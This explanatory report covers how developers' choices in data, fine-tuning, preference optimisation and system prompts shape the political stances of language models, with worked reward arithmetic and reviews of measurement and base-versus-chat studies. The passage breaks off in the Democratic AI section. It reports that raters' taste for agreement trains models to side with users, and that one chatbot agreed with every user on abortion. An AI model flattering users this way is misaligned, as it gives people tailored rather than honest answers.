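# How the values of those who control AI training shape the political positions models express

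## How a training objective becomes a political answer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on such models. OpenAI and Google each report more than 900 million monthly users, and many of those people ask about politics, as Timoneda (2026) notes in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. The replies often favour a side. A model's political position is the stance that its reply states or favours, whether or not the model believes anything.

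People shape a model's political positions mostly through the training objective, and seldom by writing the positions down directly. The objective is whatever the model earns reward for during training, including the ratings, written principles or votes that define the reward. Researchers ask whether a model trained on what most people prefer ends up more or less friendly to personal freedom than one trained on what a small group prefers. They also ask what happens to the model's answers when a company, an owner or a government presses for changes to the objective. Both questions depend on how training works, and the dispute over whether the state should abolish the death penalty is enough to show this.

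### From raw text to a finished chatbot

Training begins with a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. Engineers at the company choose the sources, filter out what they consider junk or dangerous, and decide how much of each language to include. The model then learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of one). The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet answer questions. In Timoneda's example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with the same question about Germany. Given the question about the death penalty, it might continue like an abolitionist pamphlet or like a column in favour of executions, because the collection contains both.

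Choosing the mixture of training texts is a value choice, though the engineers who make it may not think of it as political. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the dispute over islands in the Aegean as an example. Turkish-language documents may more often support Turkey's position and Greek-language documents Greece's, and a model probably draws more on texts in the language of the question. Whoever sets each language's share of the training texts therefore also partly sets the balance of arguments in them. The same could easily hold for capital punishment, which some countries abolished long ago and others still practise.

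Post-training, which covers all training after the base model, turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers that company staff or contractors have written or chosen. Timoneda cites work in which about 13,000 pairs of prompts and answers, or even 1,000, taught a model to follow instructions on subjects the examples didn't cover. So a small number of people can influence how a model answers questions on many subjects. If their examples on contested subjects present both sides without reaching a conclusion, the model will probably treat the death penalty that way even if no example mentions it.

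Preference optimisation then pushes the model towards answers that raters prefer. In the version Timoneda describes, the model writes between four and nine answers to each prompt and human raters rank them. The rankings train a second model, the reward model, which then scores new answers in the raters' place. The reward model for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, had a training set of 33,000 prompts. The company writes a codebook for the raters, full of judgment calls about human values, and the raters fill its gaps with their own opinions. Raters also tend to like agreement, which teaches the model to side with whatever view the user has expressed. Some developers train directly on the comparisons without a reward model, and some have another language model do much of the comparing.

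A constitution, a written list of principles used to judge a model's answers during training, can supply the standard for those comparisons. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. Timoneda observes that whoever writes such rules has to decide which questions have a right answer, which are matters of opinion, and whose views deserve a hearing. The drafters may well treat whether the death penalty deters murder as a question of evidence and whether the state should abolish it as a matter of opinion, and they make that choice before any rater sees a prompt.

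The final layer involves no training. It includes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. The operator can rewrite it in minutes, for example to forbid or allow opinions on capital punishment. Even a line with no political content can affect the model's answers. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models the system prompt "You are a tax accountant." and found that their answers moved towards approval of hierarchical authority, although their broad ratings of the world as good or safe barely changed. Companies can also add classifiers that block a request before the model receives it, or filters that alter the reply before the user sees it.

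Developers disclose only part of this process, so an outsider usually cannot tell which step produced a given answer. Only comparisons of models before and after post-training reveal much about which stage matters most. In an opinion article, *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power*, Peter (2025) argues that control lies in post-training, where a company determines which of the many views in the raw text the chatbot will repeat, far more cheaply than by retraining from scratch. Peter adds that outsiders can use the same cheap methods to re-align a model for their own community, but concedes that the original text still shapes much of what any model produces.

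### How 60% of raters can become 98% of answers

Preference optimisation has an explicit mathematical form, so we can calculate what it does to a disagreement among raters. Suppose the raters see two answers to the question about the death penalty. Answer A argues for abolition and answer B argues for retention, and 60% of the raters choose A.

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores. It assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on their scores, r_A and r_B:

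P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here exp is the exponential function. Write p for the share of raters who choose A, and r for the gap between the two scores, r_A − r_B. Solving for the gap gives

r = ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. With p = 0.6 the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.405. An even split among raters would give a gap of zero, and a 90% majority a gap of about 2.2.

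The developer now trains the chatbot to earn a high score. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the developer trains for nothing else, the model with the highest average score always gives the answer that most raters prefer, even if only 51% prefer it. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard form of preference optimisation.) This is because shifting any probability from the lower-scoring answer to the higher-scoring one raises the average, however small the gap between their scores.

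Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is normally the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, multiplied by a number β (beta) that the developer sets. Training then adjusts the model's probabilities to maximize the average reward minus the penalty.

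With two answers the solution is short. Let q₀ be the starting model's probability of giving A, and q the probability after training. Moving a little more probability to A gains r, and costs β times the distance the model has already travelled in log-odds. The best stopping point is where gain and cost are equal:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = ln(q₀ / (1 − q₀)) + r/β

For any number of answers, the same reasoning gives

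π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

In this formula, y is an answer, π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives it, π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and r(y) is its reward score. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each result by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. The smaller β is, the more differences in reward move the model away from its starting point.

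The table gives the share of answers that favour abolition for three values of β.

| β | 60% of raters prefer A, even starting model | 60% prefer A, starting model gives A 20% of the time | 51% prefer A, even starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% | 51% |
| 0.4 | 73% | 41% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 94% | 60% |

At β = 1, if the starting model gives both answers equally often, the chatbot reproduces the raters' split. At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the gap of 0.405 by ten, which makes the odds about 58 to 1, although no rater has changed their mind or feels more strongly. The view of the 40% who preferred retention now appears in fewer than two answers out of a hundred, and since most users ask a question once, nearly all of them will read a case for abolition. An engineer may have chosen β for reasons unrelated to politics, such as fluency or stable training.

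The middle column shows that at β = 1, a model that began with a strong lean towards retention still favours it 73% of the time, against the wishes of most raters. Xiao and colleagues study this effect and reserve the name "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where the starting model already gives one answer almost all the probability and the ratings have little effect. This collapse comes from a lopsided starting model, whereas the 98% above comes from a small β, and a real system can have both problems. In their experiments on two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting model's relative probabilities for pairs of answers clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward model's were much more spread out. They suspect that some of this lopsidedness reflects length rather than opinion, because the probability of a text shrinks with every token and the longer of two answers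 is usually far less probable.

Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the optimum matches the proportions in the reward model. It cut their measure of mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57 on the Llama model and from 1.16 to 0.68 on the other. This is a real improvement, but much of the mismatch remains. The measure also tests only agreement with the reward model, which may itself misrepresent the raters.

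Researchers describe the penalty's protective effect differently. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that no answer's probability falls to exactly zero if the starting model gave every answer some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and treats the penalty as a counterweight that developers must tune with care. The example is consistent with both. At β = 0.1, Answer B still has a probability of 1.7%, but someone who wants to hear the case for retention will rarely see it.

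The 98% figure also depends on three assumptions that real training only partly meets. The first is that all raters share one pooled reward, so the formula treats a 60–40 split as indecision common to all raters, when it may reflect two groups with firm, opposing views. The second is that the reward model fits the ratings perfectly. The third is that training continues to the optimum. Developers may stop earlier, as Xiao and colleagues believe OpenAI does, which leaves the model closer to where it started.

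Real prompts also have more than two possible answers. A third answer, C, might set out both sides and take neither, and the codebook might lead four in five raters to prefer it to A. For a model that starts out equally likely to give A or C, the odds of C over A would then pass a million to one at β = 0.1. A preference for balance can thus become a near-uniform refusal to take a position, through the same arithmetic that turns a modest majority for abolition into a near-uniform position.

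### Whose majority

The 60% in the example is a share of raters, who may not represent any wider population. Majority alignment means training a system to produce what most members of a stated population prefer. Elite alignment means training it to produce what a small group prefers, such as experts, company staff, the wealthy or officials. Ordinary preference optimisation resembles a vote, but the company chooses the raters and uses a codebook to tell them what to look for. Without evidence that the raters mirror a population, it is therefore closer to elite alignment. If 60% of a country's citizens favoured keeping the death penalty while 60% of the raters favoured abolishing it, training with a small β would produce a chatbot that almost always favoured abolition. Raters often disagree. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two earlier training projects that covered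 general requests, and one would expect more conflict over executions.

Personal freedom means letting people decide matters such as speech, religion, sexuality or drug use without state or social compulsion. A law against cannabis clearly concerns personal freedom in this sense, but the death penalty mostly does not. The formula favours neither liberty nor compulsion. If 60% of raters prefer the answer that defends a ban on cannabis, a small β produces a chatbot that defends the ban 98% of the time. If 60% prefer the opposing answer, the chatbot opposes the ban just as often. The political content has to come from the people whose preferences are used and from the method of combining those preferences, such as a pooled reward or a vote on whole policies.

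### Measuring a political position

The way a question is asked affects the political position a trained chatbot expresses. Researchers usually use a forced-choice questionnaire, most often the Political Compass Test, which has been online since 2001. It has 62 propositions, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. Proposition 43 is "The death penalty should be an option for the most serious crimes." The test scores respondents on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian, both running from −10 to +10. The social scale is closer to a measure of personal freedom than the economic one, although it combines views on disciplining children with views on cannabis and sex.

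In the best-known criticism of using the Political Compass Test on language models, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 earlier papers that had done so. Ten of those papers used prompts meant to make the model pick an option, which discarded its ordinary behaviour to get a score. When the researchers gave the test to ten models without that pressure, four never picked an option, a fifth did so only once, and even the most compliant gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of 100 replies without a valid answer, 95% stressed that the model could not express an opinion and 63% argued both sides.

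When forced to choose, the models changed their answers in response to trivial changes in wording. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that most of the earlier papers had tested, scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social scale when asked how it "perceived" each proposition. When told to "state" its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. That shift was larger than the distance the test's own website put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Across ten paraphrases, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions, though every version placed it in the libertarian left.

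Röttger and colleagues also asked models to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post or a reply to a reporter. On roughly one proposition in three, GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in prose, and no proposition showed the reverse pattern. The answers that changed generally moved to the right on economics and towards the libertarian end on social questions. This matters for any claim about personal freedom, because part of a model's apparent authoritarianism on a questionnaire may be a tendency to agree with whatever proposition it is given.

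One likely reason a change of verb has so much influence follows from the optimum formula. If post-training has given nearly all the probability to a balanced answer, a forced choice rules that answer out, and the result depends on the relative odds of the remaining answers, among which raters may have expressed hardly any preference. Another likely reason is the scoring. Röttger and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero, so each model always gave its most probable answer. A model that leans 51 to 49 towards agreement then counts as agreeing, and a shift of two points makes it count as disagreeing.

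Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, built a test that takes account of this. They tested eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and option order for each model and setting. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each option rather than a single choice. They found that setting the temperature to zero does not remove a model's uncertainty, which reappears as greater sensitivity to the prompt. Language was among the strongest outside influences, often moving a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and instructions and answer format also mattered. These shifts are much smaller than the jump Röttger and colleagues saw in GPT-3.5, perhaps partly because the models are newer and the measurement is finer.

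The study also shows that a model can score near the centre without being moderate. With the standard order of options, a model that always picks the first one scores 0 on the economic scale and +4.36 on the social scale, an authoritarian score that comes entirely from the layout. Debevc and colleagues reversed the order of options and labels to cancel such effects, so that any mechanical strategy of this type scores exactly at the centre. The smallest Gemma model also scored there. Its individual answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction 50% of the time, as expected from chance, so its central position reflected a failure to respond to the propositions. The largest Gemma model's answers pointed in that direction 71% of the time on economic items and 70% on social ones. When instructed to be centrist, that model gave much milder answers, but most stayed on the same side.

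Larger models still lean libertarian-left after much averaging, and other evidence supports a stable general direction. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote on real parliamentary motions under reworded prompts. Smaller models sometimes changed their votes, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly stable. GPT-3.5 had often contradicted itself on the Political Compass, so perhaps a concrete motion leaves less to interpretation than a slogan about free markets. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Compass because models lean the same way on other questionnaires, but grants that fixed options miss much of what a model would write freely. Stances on single issues are less stable. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* tested nine models on 24 issues, and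 the stance held under every prompting method in 118 of the 216 combinations.

In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) used language models to simulate populations of respondents, and the political divisions that appeared also depended heavily on how the choices were elicited. Some researchers now ask several kinds of questions about the same material. For example, *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) pairs each politician's social media post with five direct questions about agreement or support and two open tasks, replying to the post and commenting on it.

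Open answers come closer to ordinary use, but researchers have to classify them. Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4, whose labels matched human judgment in 99% to 100% of a sample. An open answer can still depend on who is asking. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six chatbot systems in which a scripted user revealed a political identity through small talk before asking about a topic. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT agreed with every kind of user, and Google's Gemma declined to take a position with any of them. Averaging GPT's answers across users would place it near the middle, although hardly any user received a moderate answer.

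Paired prompts test for political bias without placing a model on a scale. The tester asks for the best case for abolishing the death penalty, then for the best case for keeping it, and compares the replies for quality, depth and willingness to help. Anthropic's evaluation uses such pairs, while OpenAI writes each of about 500 prompts in five versions with different political slants, and the companies' definitions of neutrality differ accordingly. Paired prompts can reveal unequal treatment of opposite requests, which a questionnaire cannot. They do not detect a chatbot that writes two equally good essays but supports abolition every time a user pushes it for a direct answer.

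## Models compared before and after post-training

A model's political positions could come from the text it first learned from or from post-training, the further training its developer does afterwards. Some developers release both the base model and the finished chatbot, so researchers can put the same question to each. A leaning that is already in the base model is more likely to come from the text, while one that appears only in the chatbot is more likely to come from post-training. However, a base model only continues text, so a test designed for chatbots may fail to reveal a leaning that the base model has.

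### Country favouritism in seven pairs of models

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared base and post-trained models from three Western companies (Mistral of France, and Meta and Google of the United States) and four Chinese companies (Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI). The models are small by current standards, with between 7 and 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

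The test uses 79 short scenarios about a dispute between two countries. In one, an aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace and B shoots it down, killing the crew. A claims a navigation error and B says the incursion was deliberate. The researchers substituted 28 pairs of countries for A and B and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the order of the countries and which one was the aggressor, so that any tendency to choose the first answer would cancel out.

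They then asked the opposite question, which country had acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should answer the first question with China and the second with the other country. If it names China both times, it is probably responding to the word "China" rather than to the dispute. Bladon and Bent kept the 31 scenarios in which the answers flipped between the two questions in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language.

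For each prompt they read off the probability that the model gave to each country's letter as its next token, and converted the pair into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(P(China) / P(other country))

A score of zero means the model favours neither country. A score of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. A negative score means the model favours the other country.

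The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though Bladon and Bent describe its training text as mostly Chinese. The post-trained version scored +2.91, raising the chance of choosing China from roughly 46% to 95%. The odds of choosing China rose about 21-fold, to 18 to 1. The "18-fold shift" in the paper's abstract is the final odds, not the change from the base model.

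The other Chinese models moved much less. The table gives their scores on favouring China, with prompts in English.

| Model | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +0.84 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | −2.47 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.38 |

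Post-training moved all three Western models away from China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Bladon and Bent therefore count six of the seven companies as shifting in the maker's direction, with Yi as the exception. This count is fairly weak evidence, because a split at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125) if each direction were a coin toss, and researchers usually want less than one in twenty. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032, but Qwen's very large shift contributes a good deal to that result.

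GLM's place among the six is also doubtful. Its base model was an outlier on every measure, and Bladon and Bent suspect that Zhipu had already trained it on some instructions. Without GLM the count is five of six, and coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in five.

For the Western companies, "the maker's direction" means away from China, not necessarily towards their own country. Post-trained Mistral disfavoured France when prompted in English (−1.46) and favoured it only when prompted in French (+0.45). These figures are uncertain, because in English Mistral gave only 9% of its probability to the two answer letters.

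The six base models other than GLM all scored between −0.73 and −0.15, slightly against China. If post-training only strengthened a model's existing lean, it would push all six further against China. That could explain the results for the three Western models and Yi, but not for Qwen, which ended up strongly in favor of China. The best evidence that post-training can change the direction of a model's lean therefore comes from a single company.

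Qwen's favouritism held up under several checks. It was strongest against Japan (+4.39) and the United States (+4.34) and weakest against Indonesia (+0.78). On average, it was as large in routine disputes over airspace or trade as in politically charged ones. Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible reduced the favouritism by 56% on one question and 36% on the opposite one. Qwen also favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, over one called Bretherland, so the favouritism cannot have relied only on remembered facts about real states.

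The last column of the table gives weaker support for the headline finding. In that test, the models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing. Qwen's lean fell to +0.84, and its actual choices split almost evenly between China and the other country. The other three Chinese models all leaned against China. So someone who asks Qwen for a reasoned judgement may see little of the favouritism in its next-token probabilities.

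Bladon and Bent also concede that post-training may simply let the test detect a leaning the base model already had. This concern is serious for Mistral, whose base model gave the two letters a combined probability of 0.04%, but less so for Qwen, whose base model gave them more than 99%.

These comparisons also don't show which part of post-training is responsible, or whether anyone at Alibaba intended the result. China's rules for chatbot answers are one possible cause, but a small accidental bias could have been enough. In preference optimisation, the optimal model's log-odds shift by the reward gap divided by β, so a shift of 3.06 at β = 0.1 needs a reward gap of only 0.306. Raters who chose the pro-China answer 58% of the time would produce that gap. Alibaba's real settings may be quite different, but the calculation shows that a strong lean in a finished model is poor evidence that its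 developers strongly intended it.

The same caution applies to the best-known comparison across countries. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, using prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, each model was then given its own description and rated how the writer seemed to feel about the person. Because the first prompt doesn't mention politics, this method is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire is.

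American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more highly than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did, while the Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed considerably. Google's Gemini rated figures associated with equality and minority rights more highly than Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which gave higher ratings to figures associated with national sovereignty.

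The title claims more than this design can establish, and Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify causes. A company's home country tends to correlate with the language of its training texts, the raters it hires, the customers it wants and the laws it must obey. Any of these could produce the pattern without anyone at the company intending it.

The two studies also differ on Alibaba's Qwen. Buyl and colleagues found it to be among the more internationally minded Chinese models, while Bladon and Bent found it by far the most favourable to China. Buyl and colleagues tested a 72-billion-parameter version using Chinese-language descriptions of people, whereas Bladon and Bent tested a 7-billion-parameter version on disputes between states, mainly in English. If the results depend this much on the test, neither directly measures what Alibaba's staff believe.

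### Example answers and preference ratings

Bladon and Bent had to treat post-training as a single step because companies disclose too little about its individual stages. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, avoided this problem by doing the training themselves. They started from four base models in the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and tested them repeatedly during training with 550 questions on 11 subjects, including immigration, abortion and climate change. The models answered in free text, and OpenAI's GPT-4o classified the answers as support, opposition or neutrality.

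For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers used one of two popular public collections of example answers. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant examples are neutral. Alpaca contains machine-generated tasks and answers, and 67% of its relevant examples are supportive. The models' answers soon resembled those in the collection they were trained on. Training a small Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca barely changed its neutral share but raised its supportive share by 15 points. The compilers of both collections wanted to teach models to follow instructions, so any effect on answers about immigration was a by-product.

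The models were next trained with preference optimisation on two standard public sets of comparisons. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this changed the models' stances very little, but their figures are more mixed. On climate change, the supportive share rose by 20 points with one training method and 27 with another, a larger change than Alpaca had produced on immigration. On abortion, the changes were mostly under 10 points.

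They attribute the generally small effect to the preference sets, where the preferred and rejected answers tend to take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. A small effect also follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. If raters don't choose between stances, the reward gap between stances is close to zero, so even a very small β has little to magnify.

To test the explanation, the researchers took 9,453 prompts from the same two public sets and had a language model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each. They then trained the small Llama model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. When the supportive answers were preferred, the model's support for immigration rose by 53 points. When the opposing answers were preferred, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition, because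 its starting point limited the change. The older method, with its reward model and penalty, barely changed the stance until the researchers lowered β.

The calculation in which 60% of raters lead to 98% of answers applies when raters compare an answer supporting abolition with one supporting retention. Public preference data contains few such comparisons. A company that tells its raters how to judge political answers may well collect many more, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

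### Leanings already present in the base model

Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left the base model's own leanings out of their study. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) followed one model through every stage, using questions unrelated to politics. They used Olmo 3, whose developer publishes the base version, the later versions and the training data. The questions asked for arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly. The researchers asked each of the 4,442 questions 30 times and called the model biased on a question if it gave the same answer more than 65% of the time.

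By this measure, the base model was biased on 17.8% of the questions. The figure rose to 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, to 46.2% after preference optimisation, and to 51.5% after a final stage that rewards answers whose correctness a program can check.

The researchers then put each question into 30 everyday situations, for example by asking which butterfly should go on a birthday invitation. They call a bias deep if the favourite answer stays the same across these situations and shallow if it doesn't. Deep biases covered 9.8% of the questions in the base model and 12.6% at the end of training, so most of them were there from the start. Shallow biases grew from 8.0% to 38.9%. If political answers behave the same way, much of what a single questionnaire detects in a finished chatbot will depend on the wording, which would fit the large effect that Röttger and colleagues got by changing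 one verb. But political answers may behave differently, because raters have no reason to care which butterfly a model prefers and may well care about its view on immigration.

Vo and colleagues also report that deep biases are harder to remove than shallow ones. Their results support this better for changes to the system prompt, which removed about 15% of the deep bias and 23% of the shallow, than for further training on varied answers. That training reduced deep bias by 4.5 percentage points and shallow bias by 10.3, but deep bias was rarer to begin with, so both fell by about two fifths.

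The base model can also affect the finished chatbot through the reward model, which engineers usually build by training an existing language model further on comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases From Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. Each model scored single words as answers to 54 versions of questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

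The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the base models, before any post-training. Christian and colleagues then built their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, training both on the same comparisons. The gap narrowed with more data, but became small only after roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built from Qwen still differed from both after that many comparisons.

The Llama-based models' higher ranking of the word "freedom" does not show that they support personal freedom. They also ranked words about authority higher than the Gemma-based models did, and nobody asked either group about drug laws or censorship. The finding is more useful for understanding how a starting model's leanings can carry through post-training. The formula for the optimum includes the starting model as π_ref. If the reward model was built from a similar base model, some of the same leanings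 enter a second time through the reward r.

The measurements in these papers are mostly compatible, although one title blames the humans and another blames pre-training. A base model can be neutral between China and Japan, prefer "love" to "freedom", and still take its stance on immigration from a few thousand example answers. The evidence does rule out both pre-training and post-training as the sole source of a model's values. Qwen shows that a strong political lean can appear after pre-training even when a working test found none in the base model, and the reward models show that some preferences are already present when post-training begins.

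### Survey answers before and after human feedback

In an earlier paper, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. They compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs with those of 60 groups in the US population. Four of the models were base models, and the other five had further training meant to bring them closer to human preferences.

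The score is based on how far the model's answers would have to move along the response scale to match the group's. A perfect match scores 1. If everyone in a group picks the first of four options and the model always picks the second, the score is 0.67. The table shows the scores by political ideology for davinci, an OpenAI base model, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with human feedback.

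| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

All four base models matched moderates best, and three of them matched conservatives slightly better than liberals. The model with human feedback matched liberals best, but the smallest OpenAI model with further training still matched conservatives better than liberals, and text-davinci-003 gave conservative answers on religion. Santurkar and colleagues found that feedback also moved models towards the views of educated and wealthy people. This looks like a shift towards elite preferences, although the study did not trace it to particular raters.

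The scores in the right-hand column are lower for every group, including liberals, partly because text-davinci-003 had become far more one-sided than any real group of people. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. A model that puts everything on a single option is far from most people, even when that option is the most popular, whereas spreading its answers over all the options would keep it moderately close to everyone. The lower scores therefore reflect both a change in the direction of the model's opinions and the concentration of answers that preference optimisation produces anyway. The models also differ in more than the feedback, so this is a looser comparison than the matched pairs in Bladon and Bent's work.

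Raters' opinions do not seem to fully explain why reward models lean politically. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on several datasets meant to teach them to prefer true statements to false ones, and the resulting models tended to lean left. Public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left, and the larger ones leaned further.

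The lean may arise because the truth favours the left on some questions. It may also arise because the datasets contain more corrections of right-wing falsehoods than of left-wing ones, or because the true statements in them share a style with left-leaning writing. Fulay and colleagues raise the choice of datasets as a concern but don't settle the matter. Work by Christian and colleagues suggests that a reward model could also inherit the lean from its base model, in which case the lean would come from the base model's training text.

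### Whether the written record leans left

Byrne Hobart attributes the lean to training text in *LLMs Will Probably Lean Left Regardless of Who's Right*, a July 2026 essay in the newsletter Capital Gains. He argues that models would lean left even if nobody at an AI company pushed them, because of who writes and what they write about.

The first part of Hobart's argument is about careers. He imagines a student with a gift for tax, who could become a tax lawyer or a journalist exposing tax avoidance. A conservative student who wants a family and a house in the suburbs will find the lawyer's salary attractive. A progressive student is more likely to become the journalist, whose articles end up in the training data. The second part is about arguments. People who want a change have to explain and defend it, while people who like things as they are seldom need to describe them. Hobart's example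 is gay marriage, which opponents hardly wrote about until advocates had made the case for it, and then they had to reply in terms the advocates had chosen.

For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled documents from the training data of three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and had two language models label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most documents had no political lean. Among those that did, the pre-training data contained between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. When the researchers checked the labels against human judgments, they found that the labelling had missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

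This supports Hobart's premise. The chosen models' training data overlap very little, which makes it less likely that one team's filtering created the imbalance. The result doesn't confirm his explanation, because a count of documents can't show whether the imbalance comes from conservatives' career choices or from something else, such as the greater share of young or urban people among those who write online.

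Ceron and colleagues also compared the stances in the data with those of the models on eight policy areas, such as migration and the welfare state. The two matched closely, with a correlation of 0.88 (1 is a perfect match), and most of the base models already showed this match. This is the strongest evidence against the view that political positions arise only in post-training. However, it is a correlation across only eight broad areas, and a model might favour environmental protection for the same reasons most writers do, regardless of the exact proportion of documents that favour it.

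The selection argument explains the later stages less well. For Olmo 3, the one model whose post-training data was available, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.28 to 1 in the supervised fine-tuning data and by 4.46 to 1 in the preference data. Developers selected or generated the examples in those sets, and Bhatia and colleagues found that fine-tuning examples can set a model's stance within a small part of the training. Some of the web's lean may still enter at this stage, since developers often train new chatbots on answers from older ones, such as the GPT-3.5 answers in WildChat. But a developer can replace a few gigabytes of example answers far more easily than anyone can change who writes for the web.

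## A redistribution policy trained to win a majority vote

A chatbot's training data mixes the choices of web authors, developers and raters, so it is hard to tell whose preferences produced a given political position. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind trained a much simpler system to divide money among the players of an online game. Its training objective was the number of votes its policy would win. The policy determines how much a rich player gets back and what happens to people who contribute little, so it has political content even though the system is not a language model and states no opinions.

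### The game and three rules for sharing the money

Four people play a game for ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive 2, 4, 6 or 8 each, depending on the version of the game. In a fifth version, everyone receives 10. Each player's amount is assigned at random and stays the same in every round. Players privately choose how many coins to put into a common fund and keep the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players, who earn real money from their coins.

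The researchers chose three rules that represent familiar positions on economic justice:

- The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share, whatever they contributed.
- The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times their own contribution.
- The liberal egalitarian rule pays in proportion to the fraction of their coins that players contribute, so giving 2 coins out of 4 counts as much as giving 5 out of 10.

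The last rule has the formula

payout = 1.6 × C × (f / F)

where C is the total number of coins contributed, f is the fraction that this player gave, and F is the sum of all four players' fractions.

Suppose the rich player gives 5 of 10 coins, two poorer players each give all 4 of theirs, and the third gives 1 of 4. The fund receives 14 coins and grows to 22.4. The table shows the payouts, excluding the coins that players kept.

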